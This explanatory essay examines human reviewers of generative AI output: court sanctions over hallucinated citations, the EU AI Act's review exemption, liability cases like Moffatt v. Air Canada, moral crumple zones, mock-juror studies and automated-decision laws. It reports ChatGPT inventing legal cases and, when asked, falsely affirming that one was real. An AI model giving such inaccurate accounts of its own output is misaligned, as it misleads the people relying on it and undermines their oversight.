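# The human reviewer of generative AI output: responsibility, authority to overturn, and pressures

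## Why do organisations require a person to review the output?

Organisations that file, publish or act on text from generative AI (software that produces new text, code or images on request) usually appoint a reviewer, who checks the output before it takes effect and can approve, change or reject it. The most basic reason is that the law places duties on people and organisations, not on software, however well it performs. A court therefore cannot fine ChatGPT, reprimand it or refer it to a disciplinary board.

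Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper in a US federal civil case, or relies on it later in argument, certifies that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Only a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, can give this certification, and they must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The person who signs vouches for the draft whether a junior colleague, a legal encyclopedia or a chatbot produced it.

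Judges have a similar responsibility. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* is headed by the line "The Senate confirms federal judges – not computer software". In interim guidance of July 2025, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) recommended that judges and their staff independently verify everything an AI tool gives them. It reminded them that they remain accountable for any work they do with AI, and cautioned against delegating case decisions to it at all.

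### Invented citations in court filings

Most lawyers date the problem to *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York suit by a passenger struck on the knee by a serving cart, although a Brazilian court had fined a lawyer two months earlier over a submission written partly with ChatGPT. The airline argued that the passenger had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, who was doing the passenger's legal work, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT for decisions that would help, and it produced excerpts from decisions that do not exist. Such inventions, when software presents them as fact, are called hallucinations.

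Schwartz could not file in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the paper under penalty of perjury, which made him the reviewer. LoDuca told the court that he had been "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. He read none of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than twenty-five years and trusted him.

Almost any check would have exposed the invented cases. The citation for the main one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, leads to a different decision with a different name. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a citation, tried *Varghese*, found nothing, and still stood by the case before the court. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it was. Reading the text would also have exposed the problem, because the claim begins as a widow's suit over a death and turns, without explanation,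 into a man's complaint about a missed flight to New York. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish".

Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he found that the lawyers had abandoned the "gatekeeping role" that existing rules give them. They then defended the invented cases for weeks after the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find them. He reasoned that a poor inquiry may be merely unreasonable, but that signing without any inquiry was bad faith. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them and write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion. Castel also listed harms to others, including the opponent's wasted time and money, the court's wasted time, and the client's loss of arguments that real precedents might have supported.

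Courts kept receiving such filings despite the enormous publicity the case got. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). This total leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and without a count of all filings, it cannot be converted to a rate. Charlotin does not think "there are that many cases, all things considered". Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), who have no colleague to check the draft and no professional licence at risk. When Stanford CIS (2025) filtered the American entries for lawyers and paralegals, 114 cases remained. A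 separate British count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached its hundredth case in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

The rate of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes most of the fall to better models and tools, so he does not see better reviewing as the main cause.

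The errors that remain are also harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the errors are now often false quotations and misstatements of law. Searching for a case name exposes an invented case in seconds, but to catch a false quotation from a real case, the reviewer has to read the decision. Specialist software did not solve the problem when researchers last measured it. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up real documents before writing. Newer tools may well do better.

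A 2026 sanction shows how expensive false citations can now be for lawyers. *Whiting v. City of Athens* arose from a dispute over a fireworks show in a Tennessee town. On 13 March, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, ruled against Glenn Whiting on every issue. The court's separate opinion by Judge John Bush (2026), *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, dealt with Whiting's lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. Their briefs contained more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. Some of the cases did not exist. Others were real but "did not even discuss" the point of law for which the lawyers had cited them, according to a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (2026).

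Each lawyer had to pay the court $15,000. Together they also had to pay the other side's entire legal fees on appeal and double costs, which could easily exceed the fines. According to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the most telling feature of the opinion is that the judges never expressly found that AI had produced the citations. They did not need to, because in their view no filing should contain a citation, however generated, that a lawyer has not personally read and verified.

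Clients can lose their cases as well as money. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's AI-generated citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them.

### The judges' own orders

In the summer of 2025, the same thing happened in rulings by two judges. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a shareholder suit against the company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company pointed out misstated case outcomes and invented quotations on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in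 public schools. He replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections. Between them, the two rulings misquoted state law, referred to people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to the defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, asked both judges for an explanation. An intern had used ChatGPT for research, Neals (2025) replied, against a chambers policy that existed only by word of mouth. In Mississippi a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and Wingate (2025) called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". Both judges described the same safeguard and the same failure. Every draft in their chambers normally goes through several levels of review, including a citation check,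 and in each case somebody put an early draft on the public docket before any of that had happened. (The citation-checking tool has AI in it too, both judges noted, so the clerks check the checker.)

A routine citation check would probably have found the invented quotations. Skipping it led to a withdrawn ruling, extra work for the lawyers who found the mistakes, and a Senate inquiry. It is less clear who was supposed to stop an unreviewed draft from going out under a judge's name. Neither letter explains how it happened, and Grassley's committee maintains that the judges approved the orders. Bloomberg Government's *Judges Admit to AI Use After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) raised the question of how closely judges review what they issue.

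### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Courts punish a failure to review output after it has happened. For published text, the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) instead offers publishers a benefit for reviewing the text.

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. A deployer that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose that AI generated or altered it. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, the deployer is exempt only if the text has gone through "a process of human review or editorial control" and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

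A news site that publishes an AI-written election report without human review must label it. The site can omit the label if an editor reviews the report first and the publisher takes responsibility for it. A "legal person" includes a company, so the Act does not require any individual to be named as responsible. It also sets no minimum standard for the review, such as a set time per article or a duty to check sources. The test of real oversight in Article 14 is in a different part of the Act, on high-risk systems. The exemption covers only text. Deepfake images, audio and video fall under the same paragraph of the Act, but they must be disclosed even if an editor has approved them.

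The date has caused some confusion because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the changes. Most duties for high-risk systems moved to December 2027 or August 2028. Developers whose text and image generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 got until 2 December 2026 to meet Article 50(2), a separate duty to mark synthetic output. The update lists no change to Article 50(4), which leaves it with the Act's original date of 2 August 2026. On that reading, the duty to label is already in force, and a publisher that would rather not tell readers about its use of AI now has a legal reason to employ a reviewer.

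### Reputation

Many organisations have a more ordinary worry, which is that a client or reader will find a mistake in work published under their name. This happened to Deloitte Australia in 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the firm in December 2024 to find out whether the system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules for welfare recipients, was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The department was paying for assurance, and one of the two documents Deloitte delivered was titled "Statement of Assurance".

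Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, read the report and alerted the media. Fortune (2025) describes references to academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released show that Deloitte had also cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and that Crawford confirmed neither exists. The report also cited a real article but got its title wrong and, according to the journalist who contacted the department, used it to support a point that its author does not make.

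The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI tools only to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and acknowledged that this had likely contributed to the errors. These were clerical tasks of the sort that a senior reviewer skims. The department said nobody told it about the AI until Deloitte mentioned it in a letter to another ministry, and Deloitte conceded that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

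The released letters do not identify who at Deloitte should have checked the references. Looking up each title in a library catalogue would have exposed the missing books, but catching the misused article required reading it. The department demanded the return of the last instalment, A$97,587.11, which was a little over a fifth of the contract, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte paid. Deloitte also had to carry out, under its Chief Risk Officer, the full review that the report should have had the first time. It has maintained throughout that the findings and recommendations stand, and the corrections it listed were to references, one case summary, and grammar and structure. The findings may be right, but a reader who has found nonexistent books in the footnotes has little reason to take the firm's word for it. The department wrote that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility"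 of the analysis.

The technology site CNET published 77 short articles drafted by an AI system, mostly explainers on personal finance, with a note telling readers that an editor had fact-checked each one. In early 2023, the magazine Futurism nevertheless found errors in an article on compound interest, including the claim that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% would earn $10,300 in the first year. It would earn $300, as simple arithmetic would have shown. CNET audited the whole series, corrected 41 of the 77 articles and suspended the project.

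Article 50(4) would probably not have required an AI label on articles like these, even if personal finance counts as a matter of public interest, because an editor had reviewed them and a publisher had taken responsibility for them.

### Does a reviewer prevent the failure?

All of this is decent evidence that unchecked output does harm, but much weaker evidence that appointing a reviewer solves the problem, because several of these organisations had already appointed one. LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury, CNET's editors had passed every article, and both judges formally had several levels of review. Nominal review is the usual term for sign-off by someone who has not examined the output closely enough to find its errors. LoDuca's search for "a flow" is a very clear example.

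The public record also consists almost entirely of failures, because when a reviewer deletes a fake citation before filing, no court writes a decision about it and no newspaper reports it. Reviewers may stop most errors or only a few, and we can't tell which from a list of sanctions.

In these cases, people outside the organisation found the mistakes. The airline's lawyers found them in *Mata*, CorMedix's lawyer found them in New Jersey, an academic who knew the literature found them in Australia, and a rival publication found CNET's. Most of them had a reason to want the document to be wrong, or knew the field well enough to be suspicious, and they looked things up. The internal reviewers had neither advantage, and some had a reason to trust the draft because it came from a colleague.

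Organisations seem to want a reviewer both to catch errors and to answer for them. A signature makes someone answerable even when the person signing has read nothing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that, in a recent Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-invented authorities. One of them, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two only. The local counsel's part in the filing gave the court another person to hold to account but did not keep any fake citations out of the brief.

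Defenders of the signature can reply that accountability works through fear, and that a lawyer who has read about *Whiting* will check more carefully next time. Castel set the penalty in *Mata* with deterrence in mind. Some of this must be true, but the effect is hard to see in the number of cases. More than two thousand followed one of the most widely reported sanctions in recent American legal history, and better software is a likelier explanation for the fall in 2026. Most of the people in Charlotin's database represent themselves, so they were never subject to professional discipline.

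The institutions that have had to respond have done so in different ways. One US state changed its court rules in 2026 to require anyone signing a filing to verify that the authorities it cites exist and that the citations are accurate. This in effect repeats, in more specific terms, the promise that Rule 11 already requires of federal lawyers. Wingate took the more practical step of having a second law clerk independently review every draft before it reaches the judge. The final draft must also come with a printed copy of every case it cites, which is impossible to provide if a case does not exist.

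## Who answers for an error that a reviewer has passed?

People use "responsible" for at least four things when a bad output gets through. Suppose an insurer uses generative AI to draft letters that tell customers what their policies cover, and an employee approves each letter before it goes out. One approved letter promises cover that the policy does not include. The employee was responsible in the sense that checking the letter was their job. The insurer is probably liable, meaning that a court can order it to compensate the customer. Whether or not the customer sues, a manager may discipline the employee, and so may a professional body if the employee holds a licence. Blame is a separate question, which depends on whether the employee had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

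The four often do not all apply to the same person. The local counsel in the Delaware case had the task and broke professional rules, but paid nothing. In Australia, Deloitte paid as a firm, and the released letters do not identify a reviewer.

### Who is liable?

The deployer is usually the easiest party to bring a claim against, because it chose the software and dealt with the person who lost out. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The answer linked to another page of the site, which ruled this out. Moffatt flew at full price and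 applied within days. The airline refused the refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would have covered its human staff as well. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page of the site against another. Moffatt, the customer, won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

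The *Moffatt* decision carries limited weight. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and rather superficially analysed. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as a small step beyond earlier rulings on companies' pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was running, so the chatbot may not have been generative AI. No employee checked its answer before Moffatt saw it.

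The reasoning still matters for output that somebody has reviewed. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which another person reasonably relies, so the result depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An insurer whose staff really check its letters could argue that it took such care, but nominal review would be a much weaker defence. How well the reviewer checks can therefore decide whether the company is liable, even if nobody sues the reviewer.

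A developer is most exposed to liability when its product is defective. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the 1980s lawsuits against the maker of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine involved in six known accidents with massive overdoses. If a technician quickly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error implying that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. Investigators traced this fault to the software.

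It is harder to argue that one false sentence makes a text generator defective, especially when the developer tells customers in its terms to check the output. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. It makes manufacturers pay for defects without proof of carelessness, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data. It does not cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

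The data supplier, which sold or licensed the material that the system was trained on or searches, is the least likely to pay an injured customer. The customer usually has no contract with the supplier and would have to trace a false sentence to a specific flaw in a vast body of training text. A claim is more realistic if the insurer's system copied the error from an out-of-date table of policy terms that the insurer had licensed. The insurer could then try to recover its loss under its contract with the supplier.

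A reviewer who is an ordinary employee seldom pays damages, since most legal systems hold employers liable for their employees' negligence at work. Licensed professionals are more exposed to personal liability because they owe duties in their own names. In *Whiting*, the court fined the two lawyers personally for breaking their duty to it, but a client's claim for damages would be separate.

Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a faulty AI recommendation. One expected that the liable party would "still be the doctor", because the doctor is supposed to oversee the system.

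### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or could have found out, what was happening. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) use these conditions to describe a "responsibility gap", in which no person can fairly answer for what a system has done. They argue that avoiding this gap requires at least one person to keep both decisive control over the result and an informed understanding of it. The model cannot take that person's place, because it influences the result without understanding it.

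Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing that contained the invented citations in *Mata*, met both conditions. He had one document in front of him and could have refused to sign it. He didn't know the cases were invented, but that is a poor excuse because he could have found out by looking one up.

The insurer's employee may have little control over which errors go out. If 300 letters arrive in an eight-hour day, each gets 96 seconds, with no break for lunch. Suppose that three of the 300 contain a false promise. The employee knows that some letters are probably wrong but not which ones, and does not have time to compare every letter with its policy. Although each letter has its own reject button, in practice the employee controls only which letters to read properly. If they read 20 a day at random, they will on average find one bad letter every five days, while about 14 go out.

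It would be unfair to blame this employee for a particular false promise the way one can blame LoDuca. But they may still deserve some blame for certifying that they had checked letters they had barely seen, particularly if they never told anyone that the job was impossible.

However, I do not think this example leaves a responsibility gap, because the manager controlled the workload and could have done the same division. The danger is that everyone will instead blame the person whose name is on the letter.

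### The moral crumple zone

Elish coined the usual term for this danger, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators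 made the mistake. But other people had designed a control room that misled them, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a filter they knew was causing trouble.

Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, shows how formal rules can leave the blame with the human operator. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged as it was designed to, and the pilots, suddenly in control, raised the nose when they needed to lower it. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. If the autopilot allows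 the specified time and the handover still goes wrong, the software has met its standard and only the pilot can be found at fault.

If a company declares that its generative AI system is safe because a person approves every output, then any error that reaches a customer is by definition the reviewer's failure. The company can announce that an employee did not follow the review process, without changing the process or the software.

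Elish sets out several limits to the concept. She is writing about how the public and the press assign blame, not about legal liability. She does not think every automated system has a moral crumple zone, and she gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. Its technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who reported pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. She expects operators to take the blame mainly just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and the news coverage of them, so it does not show how often operators are blamed in this way.

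It can also be hard to tell a scapegoat from someone who was partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking, whenever the car drove itself. Police also believed the driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's argument fits the way the blame was divided, but the driver did have control over whether to watch the road.

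### Can the reviewer refuse to sign?

The writer Cory Doctorow puts more weight on who arranged the work. His *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* starts from the "centaur" of automation theory, a person assisted by a machine. A "reverse centaur" is a person who assists a machine. Doctorow was a centaur when he used software to transcribe about 30 hours of podcasts to find a quotation, then checked it against the audio. He chose the tool, the task and how much to check.

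Doctorow's example of a reverse centaur is the freelance writer of a summer reading guide, published by Hearst in 2025, that recommended books that do not exist. The writer apologised and took most of the ridicule. Jason Koebler of 404 Media noticed that the same person had written almost all of the 64-page supplement. When Koebler worked on such lists as an intern, three interns shared the work, supervised by an experienced journalist and supported by a fact-checking department. Doctorow concludes that the freelancer's real job was to be the human in the loop for an AI (the person who must act before its output takes effect), on a schedule that made it impossible to do the job well. He borrows Dan Davies's phrase "accountability sink" for someone whose job is to take the blame.

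Doctorow campaigns against the AI industry, and part of his argument is inference. He concedes that nobody knows whether the writer's boss required the use of AI. If the writer chose it to take on more work than one person could do, the writer looks more like a careless centaur. The workload is still good evidence about the publisher, which could have guessed that one person producing 64 pages of lists would do little fact-checking.

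The obvious reply to both Elish and Doctorow is that nobody has to sign. A professional's signature has value because they can withhold it, and a person who signs anyway has accepted the risk. This seems right to me in LoDuca's case. He could have asked for copies of the cases or told his colleague to find another lawyer without much trouble.

Whether the reply works elsewhere depends on details that Elish uses to compare accidents, such as what the operators knew and whether they could act on it. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. A reviewer who cannot see the AI's sources is in a similar position, because they have no particular reason to refuse any one item. The Air France pilots had enough information, but in Elish's view the system had left them badly placed to act on it. A reviewer who spots problems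 but has a quota to meet is more like these pilots.

The insurer's employee can decline to approve one suspicious letter. To sign only the letters they have properly checked, they would have to decline about 280 a day, and would probably soon lose the job. A freelancer can turn down an impossible commission but loses the fee. The reply holds when reviewers have enough time to find grounds for refusing and can refuse with consequences they can bear. It is weakest for low-paid people reviewing at high volume, who are also the easiest to replace with someone who will sign.

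### How mock jurors judge doctors

Doctorow also applies his argument to medicine. Miessler's *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* quotes him as saying that the radiologist's real job is "to take the blame for the AI's mistakes". In experiments that bear on this, researchers asked members of the public to judge invented malpractice cases. The AI in these cases reads scans or recommends doses and does not write text, so the results are only a rough guide to generative AI.

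Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. Each judged one case in which a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and another in which a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether an AI was involved, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate.

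In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. That share fell to half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had not. Among participants who were told how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, only a third sided with the patient when both had missed the bleed. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, suspects that people who aren't told the error rate assume AI gets everything right.

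These radiologists lost the most support when they disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right. When they passed an AI's mistake, they lost no more support than when they made the same mistake alone. This is nearly the opposite of Doctorow's claim, at least among people reading a short description of a case.

The same group then tested whether a different routine would protect the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on 282 new participants, who all read about a radiologist overruling an AI that had correctly flagged a brain bleed. The radiologist either read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or read it both before and after seeing the result. The patient in the case then received t-PA, a drug that is dangerous if the brain is bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage, according to *Radiologist-AI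 workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 52.9% when the radiologist read it twice. The article interprets the gap as a penalty for doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, but that can't be right, since the radiologist rejected the AI's finding both times. More likely, an independent first reading made the disagreement look considered. The extra reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that the legal risk of wrongly disagreeing with an AI gives radiologists a reason to go along with it, and that patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests.

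Other experiments tested treatment advice. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who remained after attention checks and other exclusions. Everyone read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

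Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, whom they surveyed in 2023 and 2024. They wanted physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts in malpractice cases, where American courts use juries. The table gives the average ratings, and higher means more reasonable. (The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

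| What the doctor gave | US adults (Tobia and colleagues) | US adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

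In the rows where the doctor followed the AI, its advice led to the harm, so these doctors are reviewers who passed an error. US adults and German physicians rated them more favourably than the doctors who had overruled the AI. In the 2020 data, agreeing with the AI added 1.22 points to a doctor's rating whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose added only 0.68.

Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a successful replication. The pattern is the same, but the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points in the newer American sample, about a third of the earlier figure. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the smaller effect may come from new participants and a slightly reworded question.

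All four experiments used short written cases in which the harm had already happened, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate before they decide. Lay participants were much more lenient with doctors who had relied on a machine than judges have been with lawyers who did the same, perhaps because a wrong dose can be a reasonable judgement but citing an invented case cannot. None of the experiments varied the doctor's workload, so they don't show whether a jury would excuse a reviewer who had 96 seconds to check the output.

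## When does the law count a review as real?

Courts and disciplinary boards decide afterwards whether a reviewer did enough, while automated decision rules are meant to settle the question in advance. These laws give people rights when software makes or strongly shapes a decision about them, such as whether they get a loan, a flat or a job.

Under these laws, human review can happen before or after a decision. If a person really weighs the case beforehand, the decision is not fully automated, and the Californian, British and EU privacy rules on automated decisions mostly do not apply. A person can also review the decision afterwards, when someone who was turned down with the software's help asks for it.

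The table shows what each law requires of the reviewer. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not define human involvement, so its row relies on guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017.

| Law | Who reviews | What they must know | What they must examine | What power they need | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | A trained person whom the deployer designates | The output's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors | Relevant, available primary evidence, without defaulting to the output | To approve, modify or override the decision | 1 January 2027 |
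| California, privacy regulations | A human reviewer | How to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | To make or change the decision | 1 January 2027 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Not defined beyond "meaningful human involvement" | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | 5 February 2026 |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | A competent person | Enough to change the decision | All the relevant data | To change the decision | 25 May 2018 |
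| EU, AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | People with competence, training and support | The system's capacities and limits, and the risk of relying on it too much | The output, which they must be able to interpret correctly | To disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch. The insurer's employee with 96 seconds for each letter could have the training, information and authority and still check almost nothing. Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output comes closest to disqualifying this employee's review.

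### Colorado's definition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. It applies to decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. If software "materially influences" one of these decisions and the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then ask for corrections to their data and for "meaningful human review".

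The definition of that review is unusually specific. Primary evidence means, for example, an applicant's payment records and not just the score that software computed from them. Peter LoDuca, who signed the *Mata* filing, had all the authority the definition requires but would have failed on the evidence, because he read none of the cases. (The Act does not cover court filings.)

Colorado's Attorney General must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The August 2026 draft proposed that, where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did (Colorado Attorney General, 2026). Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the deployer would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Automated decision-making technology could not assist in the review. The deployer would have 45 days to reply, with reasons specific to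 the evidence, and would have to record the reviewer's training, the evidence available and the times of the review. The times may be the most useful part, since a log of 300 approvals in one working day would be very hard to defend.

The draft goes well beyond the statute, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The Attorney General issued a revised draft on 6 October, but Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that it still required too much. In the Chamber's view, the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. However, the definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

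The deployer owes the right to review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft lists seven factors to weigh, including the harm, whether it can be undone, the cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. A deployer that refuses a review would have to justify the refusal with specific evidence. Under the draft, review is presumed reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, and the loss of a home counts as such a case.

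An example in the same draft suggests that a very limited review could be permissible. A shop's software turns down a customer for a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as designed and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but doesn't substantively examine the underlying evidence. This review would catch a software fault, but it is hard to reconcile with a statute that directs reviewers to consider primary evidence.

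The timing of enforcement is also uncertain. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and until 2030 the office must usually give a deployer 60 days to correct a fixable violation. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended because the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law. The October draft nevertheless keeps the January start date. In a covering letter quoted by Crenshaw, the Attorney General promises to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

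### How much involvement takes a tool outside the rules?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

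The scope of Article 22 therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "solely". If any human involvement took a decision outside the article, a bank could avoid it by having a clerk click "approve". The 2017 guidelines rule out such nominal review by requiring a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Human review at the lender does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22, because the bureau may already have made the real decision.

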